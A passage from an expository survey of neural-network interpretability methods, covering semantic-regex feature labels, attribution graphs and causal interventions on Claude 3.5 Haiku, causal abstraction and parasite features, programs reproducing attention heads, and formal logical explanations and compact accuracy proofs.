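Boggust and colleagues tested whether 24 AI experts from their own organisation understood the patterns. Each expert saw three patterns and three of the longer prose labels, all for different features from a set of 12 in GPT-2. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss, so a high score meant that the expert could distinguish phrases that activate the feature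 from similar ones that do not.

Readers of patterns did at least as well as readers of prose on 9 of the 12 features. This is suggestive but weak evidence. Only about six people read each description, and if the two formats were equally good and never tied, patterns would still win at least nine of the twelve comparisons 7% of the time by chance. Boggust and colleagues say they wanted insight into how people read the descriptions rather than a precise measurement.

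The mistakes are more informative. One feature fired on variants of "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase often indicates "anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". A participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The pattern `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` didn't include the distracting detail. A short prose label might have avoided the problem too, but the study didn't include any.

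Prose did substantially better on two features because the patterns were too terse. One fires on days of the week within full sentences. Many readers of `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, while the prose label "days of the week indicating specific events" led people to write longer phrases. The researchers also mention an example from outside the study, `[:field musician:]`, which describes a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians. A reader could easily expect that feature to fire on "guitarist".

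The participants needed little training and asked more questions about the prose than about the patterns. This suggests that structured languages are not only for specialists, although all the participants worked with language models and had a summary of the notation beside each question.

Boggust and colleagues considered only features whose two descriptions both had a detection score above 75%, then chose 12 by hand after checking that the descriptions were accurate. This is a sensible way to test clarity, because a reader's mistakes then come from the wording rather than from a false description. But it limits what the study can establish, because it excludes every feature that one of the formats cannot describe well.

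### Features that do not fit the language

The notation can easily express a feature with two unrelated triggers, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. With many triggers, the pattern becomes an unintelligible list. Boggust and colleagues report one pattern that joins "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then", an arrow and more, all in the context "syntax". Mu and Andreas had the same difficulty with their formulas. When they inspected 128 neurons, they judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms.

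Prose does not solve this problem, but it can describe triggers that are hard to express as categories of words. A Llama neuron that Liu and colleagues examined responds to mentions of calculation, to the start of comments in program code, and apparently to incomplete or faulty code. Faultiness is a property of a whole passage, and a semantic regex could describe it only by putting the phrase "faulty code" into a context, where the phrase would work just like prose.

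*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) combines a format made of separate components with a search that revises the explanation step by step. They report that both improved the explanations, which they tested on sentences chosen to be close to the feature's real triggers. This suggests that a structured format can help describe a feature with several triggers if the method also looks for them.

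Semantic regexes lack the rules needed to describe some behaviour. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of GPT-2's attention heads and found three kinds of rule. A skip-gram rule makes a feature fire when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If". An absence rule stops a feature from firing when a particular word is present. One feature fires on "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" appears elsewhere in the text. A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. For example, one feature fires more strongly when "games" appears several times.

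Semantic regexes cannot express negation, counting or sequences with gaps between elements, all of which are easy to state in English. But in either format, an explainer given only the examples that activate a feature most strongly is unlikely to discover that a certain word suppresses it, because that word is missing from the examples. Friedman and colleagues found such absence rules in over a quarter of the first-layer features they examined. To confirm the effect, they added suppressing words to texts on which the features fired, and the activation fell further with each copy.

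Skip-gram rules describe features precisely, but most features needed around 100 rules for a good description. Features in later layers needed more, and the rules still fitted them less well. Rules in the first layer refer to tokens, so a machine can apply them without judgement. In later layers, they refer to other features, and a reader needs labels for those.

### Turning a structured record into prose

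A system can also use both formats by recording facts about a network in a fixed structure and then having a language model write them up. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) did this for an image classifier in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*. For each decision, they traced the output back through the network to find the ten most influential neurons. An existing labelling program supplied a phrase for each neuron, such as "the ocean", and they recorded where in the image the neuron was active. GPT-4 then turned this record into a paragraph.

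The paragraphs kept much of the important information. Annotators read them and chose up to five neurons from a list, which the researchers then switched off. The network changed its answer in 66% of cases, compared with 20% and 19% for texts from two systems that did not draw on the network's neurons. The researchers did not give the record to other annotators, so the test doesn't show how much information the rewriting lost.

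Annotators who compared the paragraphs with the records found added information in 8% and important omissions in 44%, and judged 58% acceptable overall. When the open model Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4, additions rose to 46% and omissions to 64%, but acceptability stayed at 58%. Overall approval is evidently a poor check on whether a text matches its record. *Quality Without Usefulness*, a May 2026 study of similar texts, calls them "Trust Heuristics Rather Than Decision Aids" in its subtitle.

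Many of the omissions were deliberate. GPT-4 was prompted to leave out detected objects that did not fit the image's class, such as animal heads for the class "dentist", and never to mention that it had done so. This makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Someone checking the network would need to know if it recognises dentists partly by a neuron for animal heads. The paragraph for a picture of a volcano mentions "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava". GPT-4 probably added the remark about lava to make the detected gusher fit the class.

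Later systems raise the same difficulty. *Circuit Insights* (2025) has a language model summarise lists of tokens that activate a feature or that the feature promotes, and the prompt allows it to ignore incoherent tokens. Tokens that reflect a second, unrelated function of the feature would look much like the noise in these lists. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini sort a model's features into groups and summarise each group's labels. An evaluator could pick out texts that activate a group's features about as accurately with these summaries as with summaries of human-made groups. On arithmetic questions, however, the summaries were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about the model's calculation.

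Additions are easier to detect than such omissions when the record is precise. Many recent systems start from SHAP values, which give each input a positive or negative share of a network's prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses networks that never received protected attributes, such as a person's sex. These attributes have no SHAP value, so any mention of them in the text must come from the language model. The paper also measures tone, because two texts can report the same values accurately while one sounds encouraging and the other discouraging.

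Some systems check the text automatically. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), which explains networks that classify items in a graph, removes any item that the language model has invented. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) goes further by having a language model extract each input's rank, sign and value from the finished text. The system compares these with the original SHAP table and sends mismatches back for correction. This can catch a reversed effect, but not an invented reason for an effect. If the table shows that a long credit history lowered an applicant's risk score, the text could add that the applicant must be careful with money, and every rank, sign and value would still be correct.

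## Causal graphs and executable programs

A label describes one neuron or feature, but a network's answer depends on how many of them affect one another. Researchers describe these interactions with causal graphs, and some parts of a network with programs that can perform the same function. Both formats allow a stricter test than most label scores, because researchers can change something inside the network and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

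### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could produce this answer either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

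To look for the intermediate step, they built a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with more readable components. These components come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs an activation. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method on an 18-layer language model.

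The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which contain the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.

An attribution graph shows how this substitute computes its answer to one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the error nodes, the input tokens and the possible next tokens. Each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of the method for models with public weights.

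The full graph is too large to read, so Lindsey and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer and group related features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph has two main branches:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin

The nodes, the edges and the numbers on them are formal, but the names "Texas" and "say a capital" are free text, and Lindsey and colleagues call such labels very rough. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, a detail that hardly matters here but could matter for another prompt. Someone also has to judge that this feature belongs in a group with the other Texas features. The error nodes have no labels, so they show only how much of the computation is unexplained.

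The simplified graph also omits a shortcut. In the full graph, Dallas features have direct positive connections to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. A reader who saw only the simplified graph could wrongly conclude that the model relies on the two steps alone.

### Swapping Texas for California

An attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model. Two models can produce the same outputs through different steps, as the two programs for adding whole numbers did, so the substitute may imitate the original model well but work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself.

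First they suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Both results match the arrows in the graph.

The researchers then computed a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group of California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This tests the labels as well as the arrows, because if the label "California" is right, the answer should be Sacramento. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the wording to fit the results.

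Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard for checking an explanation, with the reservation that the features researchers manipulate belong to the transcoder. The answer still comes from the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that fail to appear. This makes the check partly independent of the transcoder. Researchers have used the same kind of graph to confirm a finding from a natural language autoencoder.

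Some agreements between graph and experiment are uninformative. The intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they estimate that even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph is also a local explanation, so the Dallas graph does not show that Claude finds every capital in two steps, although the Oakland graph has the same form.

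### Causal abstraction

Attribution graphs start from the network and look for a readable account of it. Researchers can also begin with an algorithm that they understand and ask whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. One might suppose that it first adds x and y and then adds z:

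S = x + y

output = S + z

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network, and setting the variable has the same effect as setting that part. Here, some part of the network would have to hold S.

The test is an interchange intervention. The researchers run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). They copy the activation at the supposed location of S from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. The same swap in the algorithm changes S to 4 + 5 = 9 and the output to 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should answer 12 instead of 6.

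A single swap can be poor evidence, and this one happens to be especially weak. The table shows what the network would answer if the location held something else:

| What the location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 |
| x + z | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 | 4 + 9 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 7 + 9 + 1 = 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
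| Nothing that the network uses later | 6 | 6 |

With the first source, an answer of 12 would fit any of the three pairs, because every number in the source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart. With the second source, each pair would give a different answer. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs.

Real networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two give the same output, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the correct output for all four combinations of two truth values. Each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network disagrees with the algorithm on six of them, for an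 accuracy of 26/32 = 81.25%, so the algorithm only approximately describes how the network computes its correct outputs.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on a GPT-2 they had trained further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to the fourth of its 12 layers, they could locate x, y and z separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the model had computed x + y fitted better than the same hypothesis for x + z or y + z, though none of the three fitted fully. The x + y hypothesis probably fitted best because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so z is not yet available when it processes y.

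The hypothesis that a location holds the whole sum scored perfectly at every layer. This is unsurprising, because copying everything relevant from the source run produces the source's answer. The hypothesis explains almost nothing about how the model adds.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms, using each for the inputs on which it worked, and left the other inputs without intermediate steps. The more inputs such an explanation covers, the less accurate it tends to be. Prose explanations have the same trade-off, since they can score better by covering less, but researchers can measure the coverage of these combined algorithms by counting inputs.

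### When the mapping does the work

A quantity such as x + y may correspond to a direction in activation space, since a network seldom has a few neurons dedicated to it. Researchers therefore often apply a mapping to the activation before the swap and undo it afterwards. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, the mapping is a rotation of activation space trained to maximize agreement with the algorithm.

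A more flexible mapping could find quantities that the network represents in a more complicated way, but it could also find things that aren't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
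2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Such a mapping exists because of the second and third conditions. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible enough mapping can recover both inputs, compute what the algorithm would return after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network return it. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, so the network could add the numbers in any order or look up the total in a table.

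In experiments, training could find such mappings even for networks that do not solve the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, it reached 100% agreement with language models that could not do the task because their weights were still random. With rotations, agreement followed the models' progress during training more closely, although it was also sometimes higher than their score on the task.

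In reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They agree that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, but deny that every such algorithm explains the network. In their view, a good explanation should help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who uses a general method to tell whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way should also manage with pictures of arrows. Someone who explains a network by an algorithm similarly predicts how it will behave on new inputs, and a mapping that works only for the inputs used to find it doesn't support that prediction.

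One of the 2025 experiments supports this, since the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. The paper also describes its theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, so the two sides disagree less than the theorem might suggest. Neither side yet has a principled way to decide how flexible a mapping may be.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear mappings does not solve the problem. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The algorithm has a variable for carrying the one, which is needed for 27 + 64 = 91 but not for 18 + 11 = 29. Replacing the first sum's value of this variable with the second's should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81.

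A simplified case shows how this swap can succeed even if the network never uses such a variable. Suppose an activation contains a number u, which is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if it does not, but which has no effect on the answer. It also contains a number s, normally 0, and the network adds 10 × s to its answer. The mapping replaces these two numbers with

p = u and q = s − u/2,

which one can undo with u = p and s = q + p/2. For 27 + 64, p = 1 and q = −1/2. For 18 + 11, p = −1. Copying only p into the first sum gives s = −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, so the answer falls from 91 to 81, exactly as the algorithm requires. The mapping has connected two numbers that have nothing to do with each other in the network. This is what the paper calls a parasite feature.

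For Llama, the researchers used a rotation followed by a linear mapping of two dimensions. This controlled the carry on sums that they had not used for training. But when they removed those two dimensions from the activations, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The mapping could also make a carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test alone is not conclusive, but together these results make it unlikely that Llama uses this feature to add.

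The mapping worked on new sums, so a test on fresh examples of the same kind is not enough to rule out a parasite. Researchers should also check that removing the supposed variable damages the behaviour, and choose the type of mapping before they see the results. The Dallas experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than many searches for an algorithm, because the transcoder's training did not target state capitals and nobody had optimised the Texas features to make the swap succeed. Even so, the November paper speculates that methods of this kind could also merge two unrelated directions into one feature.

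### Programs for attention heads

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why an attention head carried information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Hayes and colleagues tried to explain these patterns with short Python programs. Each program receives only the text and has to produce the head's attention matrix.

They first recorded the matrices of every head on children's stories from TinyStories. For each head, they put a summary of the strongest weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a function meant to reproduce the pattern on any sentence. In the prompt, they suggested looking for rules based on position or grammar. After scoring the function, they showed the model the function's best and worst results and asked for one revision. The whole collection of functions cost about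 $150.

The simplest useful program sends all the weight to the first token:

```python
def attend_to_first(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    return [[1.0] + [0.0] * (n - 1) for _ in range(n)]
```

The score is the overlap between the real matrix A and the program's matrix Â:

overlap = Σᵢⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

The overlap is the ratio that Mu and Andreas used for pixels, adapted to weights between 0 and 1. Suppose a head's matrix for three tokens has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the program above predicts (1, 0, 0) for every row. The smaller of the two values at each position add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, and the larger values add up to 1 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 3.6, so the overlap is 2.4/3.6 ≈ 0.67.

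In this example, the program puts 80% of the weight (2.4 of 3 units) in the right place. The overlap is lower because misplaced weight counts twice, once where the program puts it and once where it should have been. If s is the share of weight in the right place, the overlap is s/(2 − s).

For each head, Hayes and colleagues then chose the program with the highest overlap from the whole collection. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. By the formula above, an overlap of 69% means about 82% of the weight is in the right place, and 79% means about 88%. The fit was much worse for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

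Other figures in the same paper are lower. The abstract gives a median "as high as 70%", and an appendix gives means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The difference between medians and means hardly explains the gap. If the median for Llama-3B were 70%, the lower half of its heads would average at most 70%, so the upper half would have to average at least 88% to bring the mean to 79%. However, the appendix describes that model's scores as generally moderate. It also gives two different means for the same models. The figures probably come from different versions of the programs or the test texts. The abstract also reports fewer than 1,000 programs, while the body reports 1,664, one for each head in the four models. The smaller number might count only the programs that were the best for some head. Read cautiously, the paper supports a mean overlap between 60% and 80% for the three newer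 models.

The best program for a head was one written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. This is partly expected, because each head's own program is compared with hundreds of others and many heads have similar patterns. But in TinyLlama the head's own program had a mean overlap of only 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the best program, so the language model often misdescribed the head it was given. A program written for a different head can still be a faithful description if it fits well.

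### Replacing heads with their programs

High overlap shows that a program reproduces a pattern, but small errors could still affect the rest of the network. Hayes and colleagues therefore used a replacement test, which replaces part of the network with the explanation and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. During a run, they swapped a head's attention matrix for the program's matrix and let the model continue.

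They measured the damage by perplexity, which is the inverse of the probability the model gives the correct next token, averaged geometrically over a text. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. In that case, the model gave the correct token about 14% less probability on average (1/1.16 ≈ 0.86).

This is the most favourable result, and the test conditions were also favourable. The researchers started with the heads that had the highest overlap, so the quarter they replaced was the quarter that the programs described best. The texts also came from TinyStories, whose language is much simpler than ordinary prose.

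When each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule in place of a first-token rule, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so not just any pattern can substitute for a head. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting the heads' contributions altogether did more damage than using the original programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference between the two until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced.

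Deletion is an even stronger baseline on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30% to 40% of the models' heads with programs caused no significant loss of accuracy, from which Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. That conclusion is too strong, because deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model can answer the questions without a head, a program that replaces the head will pass the test whatever it computes, as long as it does no harm.

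Many of these removable heads put most of their attention on the first token. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at the first token does not depend on later words, so such a head passes on much the same information at every position in the text. The program that attends to the first token describes these heads correctly, but replacing them is a weak test of it, since they can be deleted with little damage. The heads replaced later give better evidence for the programs, because deleting them does clear damage and replacing them with programs does less.

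### What running code gains and leaves out

A program needs no language model to turn it into numbers, unlike the prose descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested inside a network, so a bad result cannot be due to misinterpretation. Researchers can run the program on as many new texts as they like, find the sentences on which it fails, and change the line responsible. They can also prove properties of it.

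None of this makes the program easy to understand. Someone who wants to know what a head is for must still read the code and judge what its rule has in common with other rules. Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the programs into six categories, which are again free-text explanations.

The programs also describe only half of what a head does. If vⱼ is the list of numbers that the head computes from token j, called its value, the head collects for token i the sum

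Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and a further set of weights turns this sum into what the head adds to the residual stream. A program replaces A, which determines where the head attends. The values and the further weights determine what it passes on, and they remain those of the original network. Suppose two heads both attend to the last name mentioned, and one makes the model more likely to repeat that name while the other makes it less likely. The same program would fit both heads perfectly and pass both replacement tests, although their effects are opposite.

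Replacing a quarter of a model's heads therefore turns far less than a quarter of the model into readable code, because the MLPs and the information that the replaced heads pass on are unchanged. Attribution graphs have the opposite gap, since they show which features influence which others but treat the attention patterns as fixed. A fuller explanation of why Claude answers "Austin" would need both a rule for why the end of the sentence attends to "Dallas" and an account of what information the heads move from there.

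## Logical explanations and proofs

Researchers test graphs and programs on a sample of inputs, so an explanation can pass every test and still be wrong about an input that nobody tried. Some formal explanations come with a guarantee for every input in a stated range. The guarantee may be that certain listed input values were enough to force a single decision, or it may concern the accuracy of a whole network.

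### Input values that force a decision

An abductive explanation of a decision is a minimal set of input values that forces the output, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output while the other inputs stay fixed. "Minimal" means that the set no longer meets the definition if we remove any of its members.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate both ideas with a function of three inputs that are each 0 or 1:

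f = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃

For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together force this output, but neither is enough alone, because the other could be 0 while x₃ is 0. Flipping only x₁ or only x₂ changes the output to 0, while flipping only x₃ has no effect.

For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is also 1, but now there are two separate reasons. The value x₃ = 1 is enough, and so are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together. To change the output, we have to change x₃ and either x₁ or x₂.

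| Input | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| (1, 1, 1) | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |

Each column of the table determines the other. If we fix the inputs in some set A at their values, the output can still change only if the remaining inputs include a whole contrastive explanation. So A forces the output exactly when it contains at least one member of every contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that do. For (1, 1, 1), such a set must contain either x₃ or both x₁ and x₂, which gives the two abductive explanations in the table. The same reasoning derives the contrastive explanations from the abductive ones. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers in general. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes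 that, as a result, an input occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one. For example, x₃ occurs in neither kind for (1, 1, 0).

A contrastive explanation lists the inputs to change, but not their new values or which other inputs have to stay the same. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add both. For the input (1, 0, 0), where the output is 0, one of their explanations is that setting x₂ to 1 while keeping x₁ at 1 gives the output 1, whatever x₃ is. A rejected credit applicant could use such advice because it covers a range of circumstances, not just one altered application.

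### Solvers and the networks they can handle

A program can find an abductive explanation by holding all inputs at their values and then releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver searches for values of the released inputs that would change the output. If there are none, the input stays released. Otherwise, the program holds it again. For (1, 1, 1), releasing x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order leaves {x₃}, but starting with x₃ leaves {x₁, x₂}. Both sets are minimal, but only {x₃} is as small as possible.

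The program can't test each input separately and then release all the harmless ones together. For (1, 1, 1), releasing any single input is safe, but releasing both x₁ and x₃ is not, because x₂ = 1 does not force the output. One can find the smallest explanation by collecting the contrastive explanations and finding the smallest set of inputs that shares a member with each. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but that modern solvers can handle it in practice.

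The solver's search usually takes most of the computation. A neuron that turns negative totals into zero is either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear formula. A network with m such neurons therefore has up to 2ᵐ combinations of states. A solver can rule out many of them at once, but the search still becomes impractical for large networks.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with 24 hidden neurons and between 273 and 1,121 parameters on tables of data with 7 to 60 columns. Over 3,755 decisions, the abductive explanations had about 20 inputs on average and the contrastive ones about two. At least half of the contrastive explanations had only one input. Finding a contrastive explanation, together with its new values and the inputs to hold fixed, took 0.3 seconds on average and at most 28 seconds.

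*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) handles larger networks by replacing most exact searches with quick upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. The program uses these bounds to add up the most harm a group of pixels could do together, so it can safely release the whole group at once. An exact solver then tries to shorten the explanation. For a network with about 8,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, the final explanations kept 224 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 280 for the best earlier method, and both methods took about 14 seconds. FAME's explanations were also shorter on two of the three other networks in the comparison, and slightly longer on the third.

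Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first such explanations for ResNet-2B, a small image network with a more modern design. Their guarantees cover only images that differ slightly from the original; for the digits, no pixel may change by more than 0.05. Even with this restriction, the networks they explained are tiny compared with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

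### Long lists and missing mechanisms

A list of 224 pixels is of little use to a reader. The list is long because it has to guarantee the output for every combination of the other pixels within the allowed range, including combinations that produce unnatural images. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in practice. Then x₁ = 1 alone would be enough to explain the output for (1, 1, 0), but the definition also covers x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which never occurs. Researchers can add constraints like this when they know them, but nobody has a formula that separates realistic photographs or sentences from unrealistic ones.

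Abductive and contrastive explanations also contain no information about mechanism, because they are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ equals (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃). A network could compute this function either way, and its abductive and contrastive explanations would be the same, just as the two programs for adding whole numbers have the same outputs.

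The same tools can produce guarantees about a network's internal parts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of neurons or image filters that reproduce a network's output when everything else has a constant value. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network, gave both the same input, and used a verifier to prove that their outputs stay close for every input near a given image. Circuits chosen by testing sample images met this standard only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the data set. The proven circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. On one set of photographs, they had 19 filters instead of 16, but finding one took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a circuit chosen by sampling.

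A proven circuit identifies components that are enough to produce the behaviour near the chosen images, but a researcher still has to work out what those components compute.

### Proving how often a network is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a different approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using an account of a network's mechanism to help prove something about its performance. They trained transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task called Max-of-K. For K = 4, they trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

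The networks solve the task using a head that attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 42 and 40, then 42 gets about 3.4² ≈ 12 times as much attention as 40.

A proof of accuracy consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and computes a number b. The argument shows that, for any weights, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on one particular network then proves that its accuracy is at least b. Gross and colleagues use two measures for such proofs:

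length ≈ number of arithmetic operations in the program's run

tightness = b / true accuracy

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 17 million possible inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but its length grows exponentially with K. For K = 20, there are 64²⁰ ≈ 10³⁶ inputs, too many for any computer to check.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head copies from one number and that everything else only interferes. It covers the largest number, the last number (from whose position the head attends) and one other number at a time. For the input (5, 9, 30, 12), it checks inputs such as (5, 5, 30, 12) and (9, 9, 30, 12). Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 5s and 9s can't interfere more than the worse of the two alone. However large K is, there are only about 64³ combinations of three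 numbers, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They use more of the mechanism, for instance that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, and assume the worst about everything the account leaves out. The averages over the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
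|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Best proof shorter than cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many values one would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were right. The brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so it needs a complete lookup table of 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values, with a score for each of 64 possible answers to each of 64⁴ inputs.

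Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, so the researchers conclude that short proofs seem to require understanding. Part of this link probably comes from how the two quantities are measured, because a proof that groups inputs together both runs faster and has fewer values to look up.

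Their other main result is less open to this objection. One class of short proofs assumes that attention depends on a single direction, the size of the number. The 151 networks fitted this assumption to different degrees, and the proofs, though equally long, gave tighter bounds for the networks that fitted it better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The tightness of the bound therefore partly reflects how faithful the explanation is.

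### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs fail because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless error or noise, small leftover values with no pattern that a proof could use. A network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. In the combined product, the direction for size is about 600 times as strong as the next one. A very short proof still can't ignore the weaker directions, because to save operations it has to simplify each matrix separately instead of multiplying them all out. Each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proven accuracy worthless.

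For example, suppose 1,000 errors of size 0.01 affect an answer's score. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about √1000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, they total 10. If the right answer leads by 1 and the signs are random, the network will nearly always be right, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the errors can't rule out a mistake.

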